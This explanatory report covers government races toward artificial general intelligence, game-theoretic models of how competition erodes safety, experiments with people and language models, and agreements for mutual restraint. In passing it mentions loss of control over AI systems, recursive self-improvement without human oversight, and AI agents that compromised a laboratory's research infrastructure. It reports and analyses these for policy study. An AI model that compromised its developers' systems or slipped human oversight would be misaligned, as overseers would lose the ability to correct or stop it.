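# Government races to build artificial general intelligence, and proposals for developing and deploying it jointly

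## What governments would be racing for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and many people in American politics and industry now describe the effort as a race between the two countries. In the strict sense, a race is a competition in which each side gives up safety or cooperation to finish first, and much rivalry over AI is milder. How much safety or cooperation governments will give up depends largely on what they think the winner would get.

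Writers define AGI differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, define it as AI that performs at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. They note that a few researchers think AGI has already arrived, while 2,778 experts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have since moved considerably earlier. Superintelligence ("ASI" in some sources) is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain.

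Developers train today's AI models by having computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, often counted in operations. Deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether by releasing it to the public or by using it for a laboratory's own research without outsiders knowing it exists.

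### Why a state might want to be first

One reason to race is economic growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. This difference hardly matters while AI's share of research is small, but once it rivals the human share, total research effort starts to grow at closer to AI's rate. They expect this to bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

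By their March 2025 figures, the compute used in notable training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Together, these give more than a tenfold annual gain. Improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, added perhaps another factor of three. These numbers are rough. For 2022 to 2024, the plausible range for annual compute growth alone was 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

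Faster research would not necessarily speed up the economy by as much. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even a brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect research to speed up far more in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where progress is limited by slow experiments.

Military power is the second reason. A large enough lead in wealth and technology turns into a lead in weapons. Some analysts also fear weapons that would upset the nuclear balance, such as AI that could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or a missile defence that stopped every missile. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such weapons, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

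The most extreme prize would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term, used it to mean "complete world domination". Nobody has ever held such an advantage, and gaining one would take an extraordinary lead. The main argument that a modest lead might be enough is that AI can speed up AI research.

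### How a small lead could grow

Better AI helps researchers build the next generation of AI, which helps them more, and so on. If each round came faster than the last, the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

This feedback can widen a lead in progress even when the lead in time stays the same. Suppose the front-runner is six months ahead of the laggard, and that beyond a certain level of capability AI doubles the pace of AI research at once, then doubles it again every six months. The front-runner reaches that level first. In the next six months it makes twelve months' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, while the laggard makes six, so the gap grows from six months' worth to twelve. In the six months after that, the front-runner makes twenty-four months' worth and the laggard twelve, so the gap grows to twenty-four. The laggard still reaches each level six months after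 the front-runner, but the gap in progress between them keeps doubling.

This calculation leaves out several things that could make it wrong. The trailing country might steal the model weights and immediately close the gap, and some analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. The pace might stop doubling because ideas become harder to find, or because there are too few chips to test them on. Six calendar months is also a short time to build factories and weapons, even with a very capable model.

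### AI's share of AI research in late 2026

By late 2026 AI does a large part of the daily work of AI research, under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of labour by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) for every workday of human labour. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude models write more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. People still choose what to work on and often have to step in. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed at least one human intervention. The models' abilities are also uneven. OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August after preliminary evidence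 of "critical" hacking capabilities, yet none of the six models in a November trial listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* met the research group's standard for an employee when tested on the group's own work tasks.

Agent hours and lines of code measure activity, and they could rise sharply while progress barely changed. The closest outside look at progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal performance data, staffing and training compute, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

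Both numbers are uncertain. Lorica notes that the doubling could be anything from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other laboratories' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3, against a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how the evaluators arrived at AI's share.

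Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why this can be consistent with only a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, and researchers speed up only the second. If compute grows as before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times faster for overall progress to double. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times the labour. Because the easy ideas are found first, Cotra puts the required increase at about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally estimate their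 own gain at about twelvefold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A company whose researchers suddenly have ten times as many ideas to test has good reason to buy more compute to test them. Once Tadepalli allows for that, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The disagreement matters to governments because they can count and restrict chips. That would give them some control over feedback that needs ever more chips, but if AI labour alone drives the feedback, a laboratory could accelerate quietly on the chips it already has.

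It is unclear how far the process will go. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up feeds the next without friction, gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period, but OpenAI expects the overall pace to lag behind its figures for code and experiments, because people spend more and more of their time on tasks that are hard to automate. The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor with no human help. "We are not there yet," Anthropic wrote in June. In December the company's chief science officer argued that developers do not understand alignment (getting AI to act as its makers intend) well enough to risk such a process without human oversight (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

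### Competition, arms race, or race to a finishing line

Countries compete over most useful technologies without any one of them winning. Those that adopted electricity late still grew rich from it, though later than the first adopters. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, classes AI as one of these "general purpose technologies" and considers the military metaphor misleading. This seems right for much of what AI does today. A hospital in one country loses nothing when a hospital in another buys the same diagnostic software.

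In an arms race, by contrast, a weapon's value depends on what the other side has. Each state buys more because its rival did, and both may end up poorer and no safer. Such a race can go on for decades without a winner, as the American and Soviet nuclear build-up did. AI for cyber-attacks or for choosing battlefield targets fits this pattern.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, insist that a race must have a finishing line, a point at which the contest is over and second place is worth little ("there is no GDP race"). The only plausible one they find for AI is the moment somebody gains a decisive strategic advantage. If AGI does not confer that advantage, the losers can eventually catch up, and losing is much less frightening.

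The feedback described above is the feature of AGI that would turn competition into a race, and it is also the least certain. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, argues that neither states nor companies have a clear idea of what "winning" would look like. Researchers at PEASEC, a German group that studies technology and peace, found that economic and security interests mix with a desire for status, and that states have chances to cooperate but rarely take them. A race is still possible, because a government that believes there is a finish line will race towards it even if there isn't one.

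### The security dilemma

Two states can also end up in a race that neither wanted because of a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make the other less safe.

Suppose country A uses an AI system to search its own power grid's software for flaws, so that engineers can repair them before an enemy finds them. Country B's grid runs on similar software. A could use any flaw it finds to attack B's grid, and B cannot tell whether A plans to, so B builds its own system. A then sees a rival acquiring the means to shut off its electricity and builds a bigger system, which leaves both countries with more to fear even though neither planned an attack.

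The dilemma is harder to escape with AI than it was with some older weapons. Satellites can count missile silos, but Rendall and colleagues observe that AI cannot easily be counted and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments can look at the same facts and disagree about who is ahead. An intelligence explosion could also put a rival who looks level today far ahead within months.

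### Who would be racing

The two leading states are the United States and China. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

Private laboratories, rather than either government, do most of the building. In the United States these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The laboratories hold the model weights, employ the researchers and are the first to learn what a new model can do. They can also slow down on their own. In the summer of 2026, after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. But a laboratory cannot make its competitors wait, and it can use the freed compute for other work. When OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra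 in August, about 85 percent of the compute freed from Astra's experiments went to work on other models. A government can impose rules on every laboratory in its territory, but not on those abroad.

Other states matter for what they supply. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already makes it a possible cause of war between the United States and China. Wealthy states can pay for data centres or offer land and electricity for them. Countries with neither chips nor capital can still give or deny an agreement legitimacy. An agreement made only by the United States and China would decide much for other countries, which might not accept it.

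A race among these actors would carry three dangers. States in a hurry may neglect safety, which at worst would lead to loss of control, where humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A state that expects to lose may go to war while it still can. And a side that wins and keeps its AI under control may use its lead to dominate everyone else.

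## How competition pushes each side to cut safety

Safety work uses researchers, compute and time that a developer could otherwise spend on getting ahead. A developer without rivals loses only time if it pauses to do this work, but a developer in a race may also lose first place. Each developer in the race therefore has a reason to take fewer precautions than it would like.

No race to AGI has finished yet, so there is no record of how much one would reduce safety. Researchers have instead used mathematical models and, more recently, laboratory games. The models are crude, but they help show which features of a race lead competitors to cut safety.

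### The original race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

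A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes the disaster. It values another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team loses when a rival wins safely. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. At μ = 1, the least capable team possible can draw level with the most capable one by dropping all its precautions while the other keeps all of its own. At larger values of μ, it would still be behind.

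Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A laboratory can be in this position if it knows exactly what staff and money it has but not how hard the problem is. All n teams then face the same decision, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and watching a rival win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is ε × es/μ. The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so it loses ε/n. The team keeps cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when es/μ = 1/n, or

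s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both start at full safety. A team that cuts safety by a small amount ε gains ε from a better chance of winning and loses ε/2 from the added risk of disaster, so both cut. At s = 0.75 the gain is 0.75ε and the loss is 0.5ε, so they cut further. They stop at s = 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. Neither team is more likely to win than before, because both have cut equally, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Both would be better off if they had kept their precautions, but a team that expects its rival to be careful gains by being slightly less careful itself.

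### How knowledge of capabilities changes the risk

If each team knows its own capability and nobody else's, it chooses

s = c/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams cut the most, since they would probably lose otherwise. Their cuts bring their scores closer to those of the strong teams, and when scores are close together a small cut overtakes more rivals. Strong teams therefore cut as well. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the formula gives s = c/2, so even the most capable team possible takes only the precautions that it would have taken in complete ignorance.

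The most capable team still wins every time. Averaging over its possible capabilities gives a disaster probability of

1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below en − e + 1, and

((en − e + 1)/μ)ⁿ/(n + 1) when it is above.

If all capabilities are public, the leading team needs to consider only its lead over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, and that would also be its chance of a successful outcome. By accepting defeat it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore stops being worthwhile once s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level, or full safety if its lead is larger than e. A leader far in front can afford to be careful, while one with a rival close behind cannot. The disaster probability is

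1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e, and

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) when it is not.

With μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

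The risk is zero at an enmity of 0.5, but full safety stops being an equilibrium above that level, and raising enmity to 0.6 increases the risk to 17%.

In this model, ignorance is never worse than the alternatives, and Armstrong and colleagues call knowledge of capabilities an "information hazard". But governments know at least something about their own programmes, so their practical choice is between keeping that knowledge secret and sharing it. Neither is always safer in the model. Openness is safer at half enmity in the table, but with two teams, full enmity and μ = 4, the risk is 8% under secrecy and 23% under openness.

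This is because secrecy and openness lead to disaster in different ways. Under secrecy, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. When everything is public, the best team takes large risks whenever the second-best is close behind. Such a close race also becomes less likely as μ grows, but much more slowly.

### Enmity and the number of competitors

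Less enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model, because a team that is less averse to losing has less to gain by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that nations could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. They also suggest steering research towards approaches in which cutting corners adds little speed, which has the same effect as raising μ.

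Having fewer teams usually lowers the risk too. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it has little reason to make sure that winning would be safe. The exception is when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

Later economic models disagree about whether extra competitors make matters worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that share a fixed pool of resources, which they can spend on speed or safety. The more firms share the pool, the more of it goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), a second competitor makes matters worse, but further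 ones make everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines how reckless the players in that model can be.

In all of these results, two competing teams are more dangerous than one team, and this is the comparison that matters most for the United States and China. A government that merged all its laboratories would reduce the number of teams, but it would still be racing the other country.

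### Luck, and the danger of a close race

In the original model, the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds it to a race between two states. How strongly a state's score affects its chance of winning depends on a number m, which the paper calls decisiveness. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance whatever the scores. A lead of 0.1 in score gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and more than 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

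Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states are more tempted to cut safety when a small cut can settle the race than when it would hardly change their odds of winning. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. States that can see each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut safety deeply if they find they are close. The deeper cuts outweigh the relaxation only in a decisive race. This complicates the case for inspections if inspectors reveal how capable each side is as well as whether it is keeping an agreement.

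If a government believes that AGI is near and that a few months' lead will be decisive, it will act as if m were high, even if those beliefs are wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded excitement about rapid progress could therefore raise the risk.

In the models described so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits AI poorly because the losing side also trains and runs powerful systems, any of which might escape control. When Emery-Xu and colleagues make the risk depend on the loser's precautions too, both sides take fewer precautions. Each side's precautions lower its own chance of winning, but its safety now depends partly on what the other side does. With full enmity and no information about capabilities, giving both sides' precautions equal weight halves the level of safety, unless it was already at its maximum. In their model, a state that greatly fears disaster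 cuts safety further when its rival fears disaster less.

They illustrate the model with several historical cases:

- **The atomic bomb.** In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. Funding for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, grew enormously, and the project went on to its first test although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.
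- **Long-range missiles.** In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of an arsenal it did not have. The United States believed it was far behind and built quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.
- **Satellites.** The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 was impossible to miss. The United States, which turned out to be close behind, hurried its own programme and launched a satellite four months later.

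The cases fit the model but are weak evidence for it, because the model's makers chose them and nobody can measure m or enmity for any of them. The missile example also concerns how many weapons the United States built, not how carefully it built them.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a related model, in which the state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, if it is fairly weak or the two rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of the model, say that a wide gap between the states lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. A large American lead over China might therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on how much China feared losing.

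In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, teams cannot stay out of the race. Competitors have more choice in two models from 2026. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can slow down or stop at any moment, and the states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* choose between racing and pausing.

### What happens when developers copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that developers imitate whoever is doing well, whereas the models so far assume that each side works out its best choice. In this evolutionary model, successful strategies spread through the population. In each round of a race, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. UNSAFE work costs less and is faster, but the developer risks a setback that loses it everything it has earned. Some developers always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and some start with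 SAFE and then copy their opponent's last move.

Suppose that UNSAFE work is 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of a setback, and that the final prize is so large and so near that other earnings hardly matter. If both developers are careful, they share the prize and get 0.5 each. If only one is careless, it takes the whole prize 1.5 times as quickly and keeps it with a probability of 0.4, so its payoff per unit of time is 0.6. The careful developer gets nothing. If both are careless, they get 0.3 each. Each developer does better by choosing UNSAFE whatever the other does, so both get 0.3 when they could have had 0.5.

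If unsafe work is s times as fast as safe work, developers as a group do better with SAFE once the risk of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s, but SAFE spreads through the population only once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers become careful without rules. Between 33% and 78%, they drift into unsafe work that leaves all of them worse off, and rules would help. Below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that rules would do harm, because developers as a group do better with unsafe work.

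That last conclusion does not carry over to loss of control, because the model includes only what happens to the developers. Spreading the setback among everyone in the race does not change the thresholds, but it still leaves out harm to people outside the race. A company might reasonably accept a 30% chance that its product fails, but a 30% chance of losing control of a superintelligence would be a risk borne mostly by people who had no part in the decision.

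Careful strategies do much better when the prize is very distant, because developers then depend on what they earn along the way. In such a long race, rules could prevent developers from taking worthwhile risks. This supports the view that the danger comes from competitors believing the prize is close. An industry that expects decades of ordinary competition has much less reason to cut corners.

In this model every developer can meet every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, arrange the developers in networks instead. A regular grid, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, changes almost nothing. If a few developers have far more connections than the rest, unsafe work becomes much less common, and a regulator might be able to influence the whole population through those few. This result could be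 useful for an industry with many firms, but it has little bearing on two governments, which don't have many earlier races to learn from.

### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of this game for money. They recruited participants online and paired them up, each in the role of a company. In every round, both players chose between safe work, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe work, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

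Only a player who won or tied for first could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the maximum set for the player's group (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had worked unsafely. A player with a maximum of 60% who worked unsafely in six of nine rounds would face a 40% risk.

People in the 60% and 90% groups both chose unsafe work about 56% of the time, although the researchers had predicted, before collecting the data, that the 90% group would be more careful. People's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict how they played. The researchers later added a 10% group, which chose unsafe work 64% of the time. The difference between this group and the others is only just statistically significant.

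The rules of the game explain part of this. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always works safely. A player who also works safely in every round ties and earns 59 points. A player who works unsafely in just one round wins instead of tying and faces a risk of only 10%, so the expected earnings are about 99 points. Working unsafely in every round lowers them to about 12. The high maximum risk therefore discourages constant unsafe work but hardly deters a small cut in safety that is enough to win, much as in a highly decisive race in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

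The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to work unsafely after their opponent had done so. In the simpler analyses, an opponent's unsafe work more than doubled the odds that a player would follow. But the effect was less than half as large, and not quite statistically significant, in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which accounts for lasting differences between pairs. Some of what looks like retaliation may come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

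The evidence for the finding in the study's title is weaker still. Falling behind was associated with more unsafe work when both players had just worked safely, but this result was significant only in some versions of the analysis. Among players who had just worked unsafely, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to do so again. The experiment provides better evidence that people respond to a rival's actions than that losing makes them reckless.

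The experiment was very different from a race between governments. The participants were strangers playing for a few pounds, and they could not talk, make an agreement or stop the race. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, so the game left out the shared disaster that is the main reason to worry about an AGI race. A government decides through ministries, advisers and armed forces over months or years, and it may know its rival well. The experiment shows that ordinary people will take risks to win even when the stated danger is high, but it does not show how often a state would.

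### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player race, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models did so 73% to 83% of the time, and humans did so 56% of the time.

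Players differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 worked unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% whatever the risk. Human play also varied much more than any one model's. When the researchers sorted all the races into eleven common patterns, human races covered all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

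GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe work was 16% in races with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. These results cannot settle the dispute about how extra competitors affect safety, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions changed along with the number of players.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% about expected payoffs. The seven may have understood the game better, though five of them are lightweight versions built for speed and low cost.

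The models' behaviour depended heavily on the character the researchers assigned them. In the models tested for this, changing the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk raised unsafe work by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured willingness to gamble made almost no difference. A simulated race between Washington and Beijing using models like these would mostly reflect its designers' assumptions about how each government thinks.

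## When restraint serves a state's own interest

If racing is as dangerous as the models suggest, two states may both be better off holding back. Whether restraint makes sense for each state also depends on what it could gain by racing while its rival held back, and what it could lose by holding back while its rival raced. These gains and losses determine whether the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, and an agreement is much easier to keep in a trust game.

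### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose two countries each choose once between holding back and racing, without knowing what the other will choose. In the tables below, Country 1's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better. In a prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for a country is to race alone:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
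| Country 1 races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 3 by racing and 2 by holding back. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Country 1 therefore races whatever it expects Country 2 to do. Country 2 reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, when both would have got 2 by holding back. Promises to hold back do not help, because each country would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

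In a trust game, the best outcome is for both to hold back:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Country 1 races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. But a country that expects restraint now does better by holding back too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, in that neither country gains by changing its choice alone. (Game theorists also call this a coordination game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt.)

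The trust a country needs before it holds back depends on the payoffs. If Country 1 thinks its rival will hold back with probability t, its expected payoff is 3t from holding back and 2t + (1 − t) from racing, so it holds back when t is above 50%. If mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 3, a probability of just over 11% would be enough.

An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma has to change what countries gain from cheating, for example by punishing it. In a trust game, countries already want to keep the agreement and need only enough evidence that the other side will keep it too.

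### The argument that superintelligence creates a trust game

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Without defending these assumptions, it argues that anyone who accepts them should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

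A rival that believed it was about to lose its independence might attack the project before it was finished. If the project survived, its makers could lose control of an AI that was, by assumption, able to defeat a superpower's armed forces. Loss of control is also more likely under that assumption, because a country could gain such a lead only if capabilities rose very quickly, which would leave researchers little time to develop ways of controlling the AI.

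Even an AI that stayed under control would give the few people in charge of it the same overwhelming advantage over their own country. They could use it to stage a coup, and the public would have little chance to prevent one if the project were run quickly and in secret. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could therefore end democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it first, which makes the situation a trust game. They illustrate why a country might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it races, because 10% is less than 20%. If inspections lowered the 20% to 5%,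 it would hold back, even though it still put the risk of losing control at 10%.

The weakness of this argument is that it assumes states seek only to survive. In the example, the United States gains nothing from winning except safety from China. A government that also wanted wealth or dominance might accept a 10% risk even if it were sure that China would hold back.

A forum post from August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a way to calculate how much risk such a government would accept. Count nobody building superintelligence as zero, winning as a gain and catastrophe as a loss. A country whose rival holds back should also hold back if the risk of catastrophe is greater than

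gain / (gain + loss).

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the risk of catastrophe must exceed 50% for restraint to serve a state's own interest. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

This formula leaves out how bad losing the race would be, because it compares only cases in which the rival is not building AGI. Fear of losing therefore cannot turn a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise how much trust restraint requires. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and each country is equally likely to win if both race. If losing to a rival that avoids catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, a country needs to be at least 44% confident that its rival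 will hold back. If losing is three times as bad, it needs to be 62% confident.

### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND allow for both games in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In their model, two countries choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating, which means giving less attention to risk. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B.

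If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war.

When its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates improves its chance of being first by 0.5 − x. Accelerating is worthwhile if

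(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the left-hand side, they are in a trust game.

For example, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's expected prize by 0.2 × 80 = 16, from 60 to 76. If c is 10, the country accelerates, because it gets 66 rather than 60. If c is 25, it would get only 51 by accelerating, so it keeps to the baseline pace as long as its rival does.

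If one country accelerates, both lose c whatever the other does. Accelerating still adds 16 to the other country's payoff, so it accelerates too, however large c is. In this model, a greater danger can make mutual restraint stable, but it never gives a country a reason to hold back while its rival accelerates.

This result depends on the assumption that a second racing country adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limitations, and the assumption is doubtful when either side's AI could escape control. If the second racer increased the loss by more than 16 in the example, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

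They also extend the model to many rounds, in which the countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Let p be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If each country chooses one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c]

is less than the extra income per round that a country earns when both hold back, compared with accelerating alone. With c = 10, the part in square brackets is 6. At p = 0.5, restraint has to earn an extra 6 per round, but at p = 0.9 it has to earn only about 0.67. Countries that believe AGI is far away can therefore resist a temptation that would overcome them if they thought it was close.

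### Agreements can survive some temptation to cheat

When countries repeatedly choose whether to race or pause, each can also threaten to race if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how likely countries would have to be to detect cheating in time for this threat to deter it. The model is a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 3.2 if it advances in secret while its rival pauses, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it pauses while its rival advances.

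If a country discovers its rival's secret programme in time, it can start racing again, which gives both countries 1.0. It has good reason to do so, because waiting would give it only 0.6. If the chance of discovery is q, cheating is worth

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2.

The expected payoff from cheating falls to 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when the chance of detection, q, is about 32%. Monitoring could therefore deter cheating even if it missed two out of three attempts, as long as both countries were willing to pay for it. But a government that miscalculated or took the gamble anyway would usually succeed. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. Even with monitoring, racing by both countries remains a stable outcome.

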